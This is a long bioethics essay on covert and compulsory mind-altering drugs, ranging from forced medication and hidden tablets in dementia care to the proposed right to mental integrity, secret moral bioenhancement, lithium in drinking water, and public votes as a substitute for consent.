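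A defendant can be unfit for trial and still able to decide whether to take a drug. Someone who believes in a communist plot involving his fillings may be incapable of instructing a lawyer but still understand that the tablets could impair his movement. The last condition protects such a defendant from a drug that would be bad for him, but it doesn't make his health the reason for the treatment. Even if the drug helped him, he could still complain that the state had altered his mind in order to convict him.

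In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 1983 lets doctors treat a detained patient's mental disorder without consent, even if the patient has capacity and is not accused of a crime. To continue medication beyond three months, they need either the patient's consent or the approval of an independent doctor. Doctors could not give antibiotics for pneumonia to a patient with capacity who refused them. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities concluded that forced psychiatric treatment denies disabled people equality before the law, and urged states to help people make their own decisions instead of making decisions for them.

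Defenders of compulsion reply that psychosis can destroy the ability to weigh a decision. That is true of some patients some of the time, but then the legal test could be capacity itself. John Dawson, a lawyer, and George Szmukler, a psychiatrist, have proposed a single statute under which doctors could treat a patient without consent if she lacked capacity, whether her illness was psychiatric or physical.

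Defenders of forced medication also sometimes say that patients will be grateful later. Stefan Priebe and colleagues interviewed patients a year after English hospitals had admitted them involuntarily, and only about 40 per cent thought the admission had been justified. Many of the patients had recovered their judgment by then. The study was about admission, not drugs, but it gives a doctor little reason to assume that any particular patient will later approve of being medicated.

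### Medicine hidden in food

Staff in dementia care often crush tablets into jam or yoghurt to avoid having to hold a patient down for an injection. Unlike a patient who is held down, one medicated this way may not know it is happening. Adrian Treloar and colleagues reported in 2000 that 24 of 34 care units they surveyed in south-east England sometimes hid medicine in food or drink. In Norway, Øyvind Kirkevold and Knut Engedal counted patients instead of units. They reported in 2005 that, over seven days, 11 per cent of patients in ordinary nursing-home units and 17 per cent in special dementia units received drugs mixed into their food or drink. Staff did this routinely in 95 per cent of these cases, but recorded it in the patient's notes in only 40 per cent.

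These figures are old, and both studies relied on what staff were willing to report. Still, the Norwegian results suggest that many homes routinely hid medicine, often with no written record of who had decided to do so. Patients given hidden medicine were also more likely than others to be taking antipsychotics and anxiety drugs, so the practice often involved changing how they felt.

English law allows hidden medication under certain conditions. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that every adult has the capacity to make her own decisions. She lacks capacity only if an impairment of the mind or brain prevents her from making the decision in question. Staff must try to help her decide before concluding that she can't, and an unwise choice isn't proof of incapacity. If she has capacity and refuses a tablet, they may not hide it in her tea. If she lacks capacity, they must act in her best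 interests and consider whether something less restrictive would work.

Staff deciding what is in a person's best interests have to consider her past and present wishes, her beliefs and values, and the opinions of people who care for her, as well as her health. In 2016 an English judge in the Court of Protection, which handles such cases, treated covert medication as an interference with the right to private life and called for consultation and regular reviews. National guidance also tells care homes to involve a pharmacist. This helps with safety too, because crushing a slow-release tablet can deliver the whole dose at once.

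Suppose Edith, who has dementia, spits out her thyroid tablets because she thinks they are poison. She always took them before she developed dementia. Forcing them on her every morning would terrify her, but without them she will become weak and more confused. If she can't understand why she needs them, hiding them in her porridge is probably the kindest thing the care staff can do.

Suppose Edith takes her thyroid tablets happily but sings at night, and the staff hide an antipsychotic in her cocoa because other residents complain. The drug may benefit everyone except her. In 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that antipsychotics raised the death rate of older people with dementia. In trials lasting about ten weeks, around 4.5 per cent of patients on the drugs died, compared with around 2.6 per cent on a placebo. Staff who gave Edith such a drug would be risking her life so that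 other people could sleep. They should first try moving her to a room where her singing won't disturb anyone.

Hiding a drug also means that nobody sees the patient object. Each time Edith spits out a tablet, the staff have to think about her refusal. It may not bind them, but it could be the only sign they get that the drug makes her feel sick. Once the drug is in her porridge, they may go on giving it long after the reason for it has gone. Edith already fears poison, so if she discovers the drug, she might stop eating.

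Relatives often have a say too, and in some places a relative or an attorney chosen in advance can decide on the patient's behalf. This proxy considers either what would be good for the patient (the best-interests standard) or what the patient would have chosen (substituted judgment). In a 2006 review of 16 studies, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that proxies correctly predicted patients' treatment choices 68 per cent of the time, mostly in hypothetical cases.

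Someone still has to decide, and a daughter who has known her mother for fifty years is usually more likely than a stranger to decide well. But her agreement is not her mother's consent. It is useful because it brings in another person who can ask why the drug is necessary, and much less useful if the daughter is mainly relieved that the home has stopped calling her at night.

The case for imposing contentment is stronger here than anywhere else so far. Suppose Edith now has advanced dementia and spends most of the day terrified, and a safe drug would keep her peaceful for the rest of her life. She can't consent and never will be able to. The drug wouldn't replace friendships or plans she could otherwise enjoy, because fear and illness have already taken them from her. A reasonable daughter could agree to it at once, and most people would probably think well of her. The case for the drug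 weakens if Edith had said, while she was well, that she would rather be frightened than drugged. Her situation also gives no support for treating people without their consent when they could answer for themselves.

### Why the mind might need its own right

Most of these rules grew out of protection for the body. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) shows that medical law textbooks usually explain the need for consent by saying that a doctor may not touch a patient without it. That explanation works for an injection, but it seems to miss what is distinctive about a drug that alters someone's mood. Some legal scholars and philosophers have therefore proposed a right to mental integrity, which would protect people against at least some kinds of interference with their minds.

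Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity". The Charter has been binding since 2009, but only on EU institutions and on member states when they apply EU law. It doesn't define mental integrity. The European Convention on Human Rights doesn't mention mental integrity, but according to Ligthart (2025), in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, the European Court of Human Rights has protected it under the Convention's right to private life, in cases about bullying, threats and defamation.

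The court requires a "sufficiently adverse" effect on the person but has not clearly explained what that means for the mind. The threshold is very low for the body, since even taking a cheek swab without consent meets it. Ligthart asks whether making somebody happier or less aggressive would count as adverse at all.

Legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel made an influential case for a stronger right in 2014. They found it strange that cutting someone's hair can be a crime, while deliberately causing mental suffering often isn't. They thought it obvious that governments should not use new technology to alter people's emotions or preferences, even if it caused no pain or bodily harm, and concluded that people must have a right against such interference. Their examples include a restaurant that adds an appetite stimulant to its drinks, an online shop that uses subliminal images,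 and someone who secretly adjusts another person's brain electrode.

Douglas and Forsberg think this argument is too quick. Governments might have to leave people's minds alone simply because interfering usually does more harm than good, which could be true even if people had no right to mental integrity. Douglas and Forsberg find three better arguments in the work of Bublitz, Merkel and others, but don't claim that any of them ultimately succeeds.

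One argument for a right to mental integrity appeals to intuition. A barista thinks a regular customer looks unhappy and secretly puts a mild antidepressant in his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. Another barista thinks her customer sounds wheezy and secretly gives him a mild asthma drug. The two drugs interfere with the body to about the same degree, but Douglas and Forsberg think giving the antidepressant is more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way. A duty not to interfere with people's minds would explain the difference. It would also explain why it is wrong to hypnotise people against their will, which can be done without touching them.

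Not everyone will share the intuition about the two drugs. Some people would be just as angry about the asthma medicine, and others may object more to the antidepressant because they imagine worse side effects. Hypnosis is the better example because it doesn't interfere with the body.

They also argue that if people have a right over their bodies because they own themselves, they should have one over their minds too, since the mind is at least as much a part of the self. The same follows if the bodily right exists to protect people's control over their own lives. Anyone who accepts the bodily right on either ground will find this argument hard to resist, but a utilitarian who thinks rights are only useful rules can say that the rule for minds might have worse effects than the rule for bodies.

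The remaining argument is about technology. People once assumed that nobody could reach another person's thoughts by force, so the law had no need to protect them. Drugs and electrodes have made this assumption hard to maintain, but the law can usually treat their use as interference with the body. Other methods, such as transcranial magnetic stimulation, don't require contact. It alters brain activity with a magnet that can be held just above the scalp. In Douglas and Forsberg's example, a woman notices that her housemate's leg is sore after a half-marathon, creeps into the housemate's room and uses a magnet to reduce the pain without touching her. She clearly shouldn't have done this, but it would be hard to describe it as an assault on the body.

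### Whether the right is too broad

Some of the bioethicists who argue against such a right agree that many of these acts are wrong. In *Neurorights in question* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024), Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel argue that some definitions of the right are so broad that people violate it constantly, which trivialises the serious cases. The worry is reasonable, because if mental integrity means mastery of one's own mental states, as the philosopher Andrea Lavazza defines it, then a colleague who tells a sad story at lunch has interfered with the mental integrity of everyone at the table. Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues point out in *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* (2023) that nobody has such mastery, because most thoughts occur without our choosing them.

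Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a narrower definition in 2017, under which a threat to mental integrity has to act directly on the brain's signals, lack informed consent and cause physical or psychological harm. This excludes the sad story. But Ligthart objects that it may also exclude secretly using a small electric current to make people happier or more empathetic, which is one of the clearest examples of what the right was supposed to prevent. He adds that courts already protect people against some indirect influences, such as threats, so limiting the right to direct ones would reduce people's current protection.

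Ligthart prefers a right against significant mental interference. He gives three replies to the worry that this would still cover too much:

- Human rights mainly limit what states may do, so they don't usually apply to conversations between friends.
- People consent to many everyday influences, for example by choosing to read the news or go to a crowded pub.
- A court can find that somebody has interfered with a right and still decide that the interference was justified. The German constitution protects even feeding pigeons in the park, but that doesn't stop a city from regulating it.

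The reply about consent is the weakest. People who walk past advertisements on their way to work haven't consented to them in the sense that medicine requires, and if walking past counts as consent, a consent requirement doesn't offer much protection. The reply about justification is better, and it also applies to forced medication, since a judge could accept that antipsychotics interfere with Sell's mind and still ask whether the government's reasons were good enough.

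Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel also object that talk of a right gives consent too much weight, because it implies that altering people's minds is permissible whenever they agree. That would be a serious mistake, but someone can believe in the right without making it. Consent removes only one objection to an act, and others may remain. Deep sleep therapy at Chelmsford was dangerous and useless whether or not patients agreed to it.

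Their remaining criticisms are that the idea confuses reading minds with changing them, and that it is unnecessary because autonomy, manipulation, privacy and bodily rights already explain most of the wrongs. The first criticism seems right. A religious group that scans a prisoner's brain to check whether his conversion is sincere does something terrible, but the scan itself doesn't change his beliefs.

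The objection that the right is superfluous is harder to assess. The housemate with the magnet touches nobody, learns no secrets and influences no decision, so what she does doesn't fit very well under bodily rights, privacy or manipulation. It does violate autonomy if autonomy includes deciding what happens to one's own pain, so a critic can explain the case without a new right. But a judge may find it easier to apply a specific rule against interfering with minds than a general principle of autonomy, just as laws against burglary are useful even though burglary also violates people's property and privacy.

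Aas, in *In defence of mental integrity* (2025), replies to both critics by comparing the mind with other things that have integrity, such as a body or a country's territory. In each case, he argues, protecting a boundary helps keep a system working as a whole. The mind's boundary isn't the same as that of the body or the self, and crossing it without consent isn't necessarily a mental trespass. This answers the complaint that the right would be violated constantly. But someone still has to explain where the boundary runs. Aas claims only that we may well need such a right.

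The boundary is hard to find partly because the mind may extend beyond the skull. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) considers the theory that a notebook can be part of the memory of a man with dementia who relies on it. If the theory is right, a care worker who secretly rewrites his notes interferes with his mind, just as she would by drugging him. Even people who reject the theory could think that she does him a similar wrong.

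### Bypassing reason

Another way to narrow the right is to look at how an influence works. Zohny and colleagues imagine three ways of getting someone to believe that the earth is flat. A speaker might argue for it aloud, or a device might produce the same words by stimulating the part of the brain that processes sound. In both cases the listener can consider the argument and reject it. A different device might install the belief without giving her a chance to assess it, and only this method bypasses her reasoning. They therefore distinguish influences by whether the person can evaluate them, and acting directly on the brain makes no difference in itself.

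They think an intervention threatens mental integrity only if it both bypasses reason and reliably alienates people from their mental states, so that their own thoughts or feelings seem foreign to them. If bypassing reason were enough, "mental integrity" would just be another name for autonomy. People can be alienated in this way even by an intervention they consented to. Someone with Parkinson's disease may accept deep brain stimulation, find some of his new moods alien, and still be glad of the treatment because it lets him move.

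That usefully describes one kind of harm, but it doesn't fit wireheading well. A drug that made a woman pleased with everything, including her own new cheerfulness, might leave her with no feeling that seemed foreign to her. The more completely it changed her, the less alienated she might be. Zohny and colleagues could still object that the drug violated her autonomy, but they could not rely on mental integrity in their sense.

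Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, keeps the condition about reasoning but also requires a lack of consent and some form of mental harm. He treats harmless interference as a violation of a separate right, cognitive liberty. He suggests that wearing a perfume that slightly affects other people's feelings is too trivial to violate either right, but a chemist whose perfume made everyone fall in love with him would violate their cognitive liberty. He admits that nobody has found a clear threshold between the two cases.

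Douglas (2026) argues in *Protecting Minds* that the right to mental integrity protects people against some mental changes produced by processes that are insensitive to the reasons for and against the change. A drug that makes someone want to run, for example, would work just as well if running were bad for her, whereas an argument for running works only if she finds it convincing. For Douglas, the change need not involve harm or alienation. It must be significant, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026). Douglas thinks that some psychological techniques can also infringe the right, including subliminal images and loot boxes, which are random prizes in computer games that encourage people to keep playing.

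### Coffee, an advertisement and a drug in the soup

Marta orders a coffee, which makes her more alert. A poster at the bus stop makes her want a holiday. That evening her brother-in-law secretly stirs an antidepressant into her soup, and he does the same every evening for two months. She becomes steadily more cheerful, has no side effects and never finds out. The definitions of the right to mental integrity differ on which of these three influences infringe it.

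| What the right protects against | Coffee | Advertisement | Drug in the soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss of mastery over one's mental states (Lavazza) | No, she chose it | Yes, if taken literally | Yes |
| Direct, unauthorised and harmful interference (Ienca and Andorno) | No, she chose it | No, it works through her eyes | No, it doesn't harm her |
| Significant interference without consent (Ligthart) | No, she chose it | Probably not | Yes |
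| Bypassing reason in ways that reliably alienate (Zohny and colleagues) | No, her alertness doesn't feel alien | No, she can think about it | Only if such drugs reliably make people feel estranged |
| Harmful interference that lacks consent and bypasses reason (Cassinadri) | No, she chose it | No, she can think about it | No, but it violates her cognitive liberty |
| Significant change by a process insensitive to reasons, without consent (Douglas) | No, she chose it | Usually not, but possibly if it is subliminal | Yes |

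Under Lavazza's definition, both the poster and the soup violate the right to mental integrity. Definitions that require harm or alienation exclude the poster, but they may also exclude what the brother-in-law does, which is what most people would want this right to prohibit. Ligthart's and Douglas's definitions come closest to ordinary judgment in all three cases, but only if there is a workable account of what makes a change significant.

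The size of the effect alone can't settle that. The barista's antidepressant wears off after a few hours, while a good holiday advertisement might affect Marta's wishes for months. If the threshold is high enough to excuse every poster, it will probably excuse the barista as well. Douglas's condition about reasons helps, because Marta can ask herself whether she can afford the holiday, but she can't question a drug she doesn't know she has taken. But loud music and pictures of happy families in other advertisements can also influence people without giving them reasons, so some ordinary marketing might violate a right like Douglas's. An EU-funded research project described in CORDIS, the EU's research database, treats this as the most important objection to the right.

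If a waiter knowingly gives Marta ordinary coffee when she ordered decaffeinated, he changes her mental state in a way that ignores her reasons. The change is probably too small to infringe a right to mental integrity, but the act is still wrong because he deceived her and perhaps kept her awake that night.

None of the definitions settles whether staff may hide Edith's medicine. On Ligthart's view, a hidden sedative interferes significantly with her mind, so staff have to show that it is necessary and proportionate. They could probably show this for a drug that relieved her terror, but not for one that stopped her singing.

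### The law in 2026

Lawmakers have done more to protect information about people's brains than to stop others from altering their brains. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that legislation give special protection to brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later, the Supreme Court applied the amendment to a case brought by Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted it. Girardi had bought a headset that recorded his brain's electrical activity, and the court ordered the American manufacturer, Emotiv, to delete his data. Because the headset only recorded brain activity, the judgment doesn't settle how the court would treat someone who secretly changed a person's mood.

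Several American states have taken a similar approach. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed laws on it in 2025. These laws would restrict what a company could do with a recording of Marta's brain, but they wouldn't protect her from being medicated through her soup.

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers devices that alter the brain as well as those that record from it, and asks governments to protect freedom of thought and require informed consent. It also advises against using neurotechnology on children and young people for non-medical purposes, and warns about employers monitoring workers' brains. The recommendation isn't binding, so its effect depends on what each country does. Ligthart describes how an advisory committee of the UN Human Rights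 Council has urged the bodies that interpret human rights treaties to clarify the right to mental integrity. The committee favours developing existing rights over creating new ones.

Ordinary drugs receive much less attention in these debates, and Zohny and colleagues find it unclear why. This may be because drugs, unlike many of the new devices, don't record anything. But Marta's brother-in-law needs only a packet of tablets, and she would have to rely on older laws about consent and interference with the body.

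## The proposal to improve people's morals in secret

Parker Crutchfield, a philosopher at Western Michigan University's medical school, has argued for secretly medicating whole populations, under certain conditions, to make them morally better. This would include competent adults, who are able to consent or refuse. Moral bioenhancement is the philosophical term for using drugs or other biological means to improve people's moral behavior or judgment. Crutchfield's is the most explicit academic argument for changing competent people without their knowledge, though he accepts that no existing drug is safe and effective enough to do this.

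### The danger that enhancement is meant to prevent

The argument starts from a 2008 article by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who thought moral bioenhancement was urgent. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu 2011) summarises and defends that article. Human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools, when people could affect only their immediate surroundings and the near future. Now a few states can destroy the world with nuclear weapons, and Persson and Savulescu expect that this century perhaps millions of people will be able to do so by other means, such as biological weapons. Drugs that made people cleverer would speed up science and bring the danger closer. Even if very few people want to cause a catastrophe, a population of billions will include some. Persson and Savulescu doubt that education can improve people enough, so they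 want scientists to look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

Much of Persson and Savulescu's argument depends on their claim that it is easier to do great harm than great good. Any driver could kill several people today by ploughing into a crowd, but most drivers will never have the chance to save as many. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign that had to reach every country, whereas releasing the virus in major airports could start a global epidemic much faster. They use the term "Ultimate Harm" for an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Nobody can do as much good, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue.

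They wanted enhancement to be universal and compulsory because the people most likely to cause ultimate harm are the least likely to volunteer, as *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* explains. They defended this view again in 2013 but moved away from it in later work.

Even a compulsory moral enhancement drug might not improve anyone's morals. Sparrow (2013), in *Better living through chemistry*, points out that a sedative gas can stop an assault without making the attacker a better person. Drugs that change feelings don't necessarily make people better either, since even a few glasses of beer can make people feel love. Someone who only wants to prevent catastrophes might not care, because a sedated terrorist is harmless whatever his motives. But a government that secretly sedated its citizens could hardly claim to be improving their morals.

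### Crutchfield's argument for secrecy

Crutchfield (2018), in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, takes over the case for compulsion and asks what follows from it. He assumes that enhancement is safe, effective and necessary to prevent ultimate harm, which he defines as the end of humanity or a condition so bad that life is not worthwhile. He then argues as follows:

1. Ultimate harm would be so bad that no cost of preventing it could be too high, so everyone should have to receive the enhancement.
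2. The purpose of compulsory enhancement is to protect a whole population, which makes it a matter of public health.
3. Officials should therefore judge it by the ethics of public health, which sometimes allows them to restrict people's liberty for the sake of others, as in a quarantine.
4. By those standards, a covert programme is better overall than an open one.
5. So if moral bioenhancement should be compulsory, it should also be covert.

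In his main example, clinics give children the enhancement along with their scheduled vaccinations. They don't tell the children or their parents, and they leave the enhancement out of the medical records. He also suggests using the public water supply or the ventilation in public buildings, which would reach adults.

Most of the argument is in the fourth step. Crutchfield thinks a covert programme would do more good than an open one because fewer people would escape it, and because people who didn't want to be changed wouldn't suffer from knowing about it. He thinks it would restrict liberty less because an open programme would need fines, exclusion from parts of society or even prison to deal with refusers. He also thinks it would be more equal, because under an open programme rich people could afford the fines and some doctors would refuse to give the drug.

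More surprisingly, he argues that giving the drug secretly would interfere less with people's autonomy than giving it openly. He defines autonomy as being in a position to govern oneself by one's own desires and values, which requires independence from outside manipulation and values that are authentically one's own. He argues that the drug interferes with independence to the same extent whether or not people know about it, and perhaps no more than ordinary influences do. As an example of such an influence, he cites an experiment in which people who had just found a dime in a phone booth were much more likely to post a letter that someone seemed to have lost. He thinks secrecy is better for authenticity because a woman who knows that a drug gave her new values will find it harder to accept them as her own.

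Crutchfield concedes that an open programme is better for transparency, and possibly for solidarity and trust. He gives no method for ranking these values against liberty, utility, equality and fairness, but says that those four have been more central to moral and political philosophy, so anyone who disagrees has the burden of proof. This is a weak reason, since philosophers may have written less about trust because fewer of them disagreed about it. Austin-Eames argues in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?* (*Neuroethics*, 2023) that which values should prevail depends on how much of each is at stake. A tiny gain in utility, for example, wouldn't justify deceiving an entire society.

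The claim about equality also leaves out the people who run the programme. Crutchfield says in a footnote that any inequality between them and everyone else comes from compulsion, not from secrecy. But citizens can vote officials out for imposing a programme only if they know about it.

Crutchfield points out that someone who is sure secret enhancement is wrong can accept his whole argument and infer that compulsory enhancement is wrong too. In 2018 he left that possibility open, but in *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021) he argued that enhancement should be both compulsory and covert.

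### Zambrano's objections and Crutchfield's replies

In *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, Zambrano (2019) doubts that public health ethics should govern compulsory enhancement and argues that an open programme would respect autonomy better than a covert one.

Zambrano proposes that a public health measure may restrict liberty to prevent harm only if three conditions hold. Officials must be able to identify a specific harm, know how it would come about, and have direct evidence that it is imminent or would be without the measure. Quarantine and whooping cough vaccination meet all three, but a measure to prevent ultimate harm meets none, because that harm could be almost any catastrophe and no one knows how or when it would happen.

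Crutchfield, in *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*, grants that ultimate harm does not meet the conditions but thinks the conditions are too strict. They would forbid tobacco taxes, since cancer may take decades to appear. They would also forbid recalling contaminated spinach before officials knew which farm it came from, and isolating the first patients with a new disease before scientists understood how it spread.

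Crutchfield's spinach and new disease examples are good counterexamples to the demand for a known mechanism. His example of compulsory measles vaccination is poor. He says that even unvaccinated people are unlikely to catch measles, but that is largely because most other people are vaccinated, and Zambrano's third condition allows for a threat that would be imminent without the measure. More importantly, every policy on Crutchfield's list is public. Smokers know they are paying a tax, and isolated patients know they have been isolated. The examples show that governments may restrict liberty before they fully understand a danger, but they don't show that governments may hide the restriction.

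On autonomy, Zambrano argues that people who know about the drug can examine their new desires and embrace or reject them. Crutchfield replies that if people could simply reject the effects, the drug wouldn't work, and a fair comparison has to assume that both programmes work. He also doubts that knowledge helps much, since two identical grey squares still look different against different backgrounds even after someone has explained the illusion.

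Austin-Eames partly agrees with Crutchfield. A man who learned that somebody had manipulated him into caring about his family probably couldn't stop just by deciding to. But people can refuse the drug before it changes them only if they know about the programme. This objection doesn't depend on anyone resisting the drug's effects, so Crutchfield can't answer it directly with his point about effectiveness. He could only reply that too many people would refuse.

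Zambrano also imagines an evil genius who secretly makes people's morals worse. If values are authentic whenever people accept them as their own, the victims' new cruelty is authentic too. Crutchfield accepts this conclusion. He argues that every mental state has causes outside the person, so none of our desires would be authentic if authenticity required more than acceptance. On his view, a display of watermelons that makes a shopper want one is an outside cause just as the evil genius is.

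As Austin-Eames points out, this makes the results of successful brainwashing authentic. Crutchfield also concludes too quickly that because all desires have causes, the kind of cause doesn't matter. A shopper can remember that she has fruit at home and walk past the watermelons, but Marta couldn't question the drug in her soup.

### A town with some refusers

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, and its council has a safe drug that makes people less willing to hurt others. If the council runs an open, compulsory programme, 700 people take the drug gladly and 200 take it only to avoid a fine. Another 90 pay the fine and ten go to prison for refusing to pay, and none of these 100 people are changed. If the council secretly puts the drug in the water instead, all 1,000 people receive it.

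| Residents | What each loses if the programme is open | What each loses if it is covert |
|---|---|---|
| 700 who want the drug | Nothing they wanted to keep | The chance to decide |
| 200 who would give in | Their old dispositions, under threat, and some peace of mind | Their old dispositions and the chance to refuse |
| 90 who would pay the fine | Money | Their old dispositions and the chance to refuse |
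| 10 who would go to prison | Their freedom of movement for the length of the sentence | Their old dispositions and the chance to refuse |

The covert programme reduces the number of people punished from 100 to none, which is an advantage. But it increases the number changed against their wishes from 200 to 300, and nobody gets to decide anything. The ten who would have gone to prison gain least from avoiding it, since they would rather be in prison than take the drug.

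Crutchfield says any restriction of liberty caused by the enhancement itself is equal in both programmes. That is true for each person who receives it, but his argument about utility relies on the covert programme reaching more people. If the drug restricts liberty at all, the covert programme restricts it for an extra 100 people in this town. He needs to show that the drug doesn't make people less free, or that the loss of freedom matters less when they don't know about it, before he can count the covert programme as clearly better for liberty.

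Persson and Savulescu argue that the drug wouldn't make people less free. If people can be free even though earlier causes determine everything they do, then a drug that causes them to do what they think is right more often doesn't reduce their freedom. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines a person's choice, no drug could be completely effective, because people's freedom would limit its effects. They add that a kind person who finds cruelty psychologically impossible isn't less free than someone who sometimes gives in to it.

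This is plausible about how people act after taking the drug, but it doesn't show that they were free to decide whether to take it. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu discuss an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents them from doing anything morally atrocious. They argue that protecting victims justifies restricting freedom, and that the machine would still leave people extensive freedom. John Harris, a long-standing critic, asks in *Moral Blindness* (2016) whether something can be a moral enhancement if it prevents people from choosing to try to be good. If the machine reliably prevented massacres, though, potential victims might reasonably care less about that question than he does.

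Most of the disagreement is about whether people lose less liberty when they don't know they have been changed. According to Austin-Eames, Crutchfield argues in his 2021 book that an intrusion on liberty is worse when the person knows about it. Austin-Eames replies that knowing about an intrusion does not affect how much liberty it takes away, and that secrecy only deludes people into thinking they have more liberty than they do.

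John Locke's example of a sleeping man, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), supports this reply. While the man is asleep, somebody carries him into a room and locks the door. He wakes to find a friend he has longed to see, and happily stays. He never tries the door, but he isn't free to leave. Discovering the lock might upset him, but it wouldn't make him less free. Crutchfield has already counted the distress of unwilling recipients as a loss of utility, so he can't count it again as a loss of liberty.

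The covert programme's remaining advantage for liberty is that it needs no punishments and may prevent a catastrophe that would leave nobody free. Austin-Eames accepts that an open programme would probably leave more people unenhanced, increasing the risk of ultimate harm, but asks by how much. He compares the covert programme to a hypothetical one that disguises Covid-19 vaccines as flu vaccines. Only 3 per cent of people in the UK had refused the Covid vaccine in the summer of 2021, and he thinks reaching them would not have justified the deception, especially since being found out could have been disastrous.

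The comparison is too favourable to him in one respect, because a population can be well protected against a disease when 3 per cent of people are unvaccinated, but if one person can cause ultimate harm, a refusal rate of 3 per cent may be far too high. But Crutchfield has much the same problem, since a covert programme would have to reach every potentially dangerous person in every country. The people who run it would also have to keep it secret indefinitely. If the secret got out, people might stop trusting vaccines and tap water, which would make later epidemics harder to control.

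Austin-Eames also questions whether an open programme would make people unhappy overall. Many might be pleased to know they were becoming better parents and that there would be less crime. He recommends asking the public and estimating how much danger refusers would pose before deciding which kind of programme is better.

### Lithium in drinking water

The closest real proposal is to add lithium to drinking water to prevent suicide. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser, mainly for bipolar disorder, and it reduces the risk of suicide in people with mood disorders. Many water supplies naturally contain traces of it. A 1990 study by Gerhard Schrauzer and Krishna Shrestha compared 27 Texas counties over ten years. *Lithium in Drinking Water as a Public Policy for Suicide Prevention* reports that counties with 70 to 160 micrograms of lithium per litre of water had significantly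 less suicide, rape and violence than those with 12 or less.

These amounts are tiny compared with a usual maintenance dose, which provides about 170 to 340 milligrams of lithium a day, according to *Association Between Natural Lithium Exposure and Suicide Rate*, a 2025 Portuguese study. Somebody who drank two litres of water with the highest lithium level in the Texas range would get about a third of a milligram, roughly one five-hundredth of the lower dose. An effect is still possible, because *Lithium in Tap Water and Suicide Mortality in Japan* cites a placebo-controlled trial in which 0.4 milligrams a day helped stabilise the mood of former drug users.

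Studies in other places have had mixed results. *The suicide prevention effect of lithium*, a 2015 review, reports that areas with more lithium in their water had lower suicide rates in Japan, Austria, Greece and Texas, where the set of measurements was much larger. A study of 47 areas in the East of England found no relationship. In Chile, the region with the most lithium had 9.99 suicides per 100,000 people, compared with 12.5 elsewhere, but in Argentina the places with the most lithium had higher suicide rates.

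In *Lithium in drinking water and suicide risk*, Kawada (2022) quotes a meta-analysis in which men's odds of suicide were much lower where the water contained more lithium (pooled odds ratio 0.54). But he warns that comparisons between areas can't establish any individual's risk. Places with more lithium may also differ in wealth, isolation or access to guns, and the people who died may have drunk bottled water or moved there recently.

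The Danish study *Lithium in Drinking Water and Incidence of Suicide* avoids part of this problem by following individuals for 22 years. It found no sign of a protective effect at levels up to about 31 micrograms per litre. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of counties, but it doesn't rule out a benefit at the higher levels found in Texas. To test for one, researchers would need to add lithium to some water supplies and not to others, so the question of consent would arise before anyone knew whether the treatment works.

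Suppose lithium explains the entire difference in Chile. Adding it to the water of 100,000 people would then prevent about two and a half suicides a year, or one for around every 40,000 people who drank it. In a country of 20 million, that would save about 500 lives a year. It would be wrong to dismiss this benefit merely because most people who drank the lithium would gain nothing from it. Fluoridated water also treats many people who would never have had a cavity.

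The ethical objections concern risk and choice. At medical doses, lithium can damage the kidneys and thyroid. In 2023 Zeyan Liew and colleagues found that autism was more common among Danish children whose mothers had lived in areas with more lithium in the water during pregnancy, though their observational study doesn't prove that lithium was the cause. The ethicists Jared Ng, Manne Sjöstrand and Nir Eyal asked in 2019 whether giving trace lithium only to groups with a higher risk of suicide or a lower risk of side effects would be better. If a doctor offered those people a tablet, they could refuse it.

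Unlike Crutchfield's programme, a lithium policy would presumably be public. A woman with kidney disease could buy bottled water, and a doctor who noticed more thyroid problems in the town would know to suspect the lithium. Under a covert programme with no medical records, neither would know there was anything to avoid or investigate. Crutchfield assumes his enhancement is safe, but secrecy would make it much harder to discover that it wasn't.

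### Whether a vote could replace individual consent

A town can't easily supply different water to each house. If it requires everybody's consent, one objector can deny the benefit to everyone else. In a 2007 report on public health, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, therefore recommended deciding whether to fluoridate water through local democratic procedures. A vote on adding lithium would be fairer than a secret decision by the water company, and residents could ask about the risks first.

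But a vote isn't consent. If 700 residents vote for lithium and 300 vote against, the 300 have refused. They may still have to accept the result, as they would a tax they opposed, if the majority is entitled to decide the matter. A majority may decide where to build a road, but not which resident must give up a kidney. Anyone who accepts a right to mental integrity will think that changing people's moral attitudes is closer to taking a kidney. Someone who thinks mainly of vaccination and quarantine will give the majority more power.

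The case for a binding vote is strongest when people have to share the same arrangement, the effect is small, and objectors can easily avoid it. Lithium in water may meet these conditions if the council provides untreated water to those who want it. A moral enhancement in tablet form doesn't meet the first condition, because each resident can decide whether to take it. Its defenders would say that everyone needs protection from the few who refuse. If so, that danger might justify compulsion whether or not a majority had voted for it.

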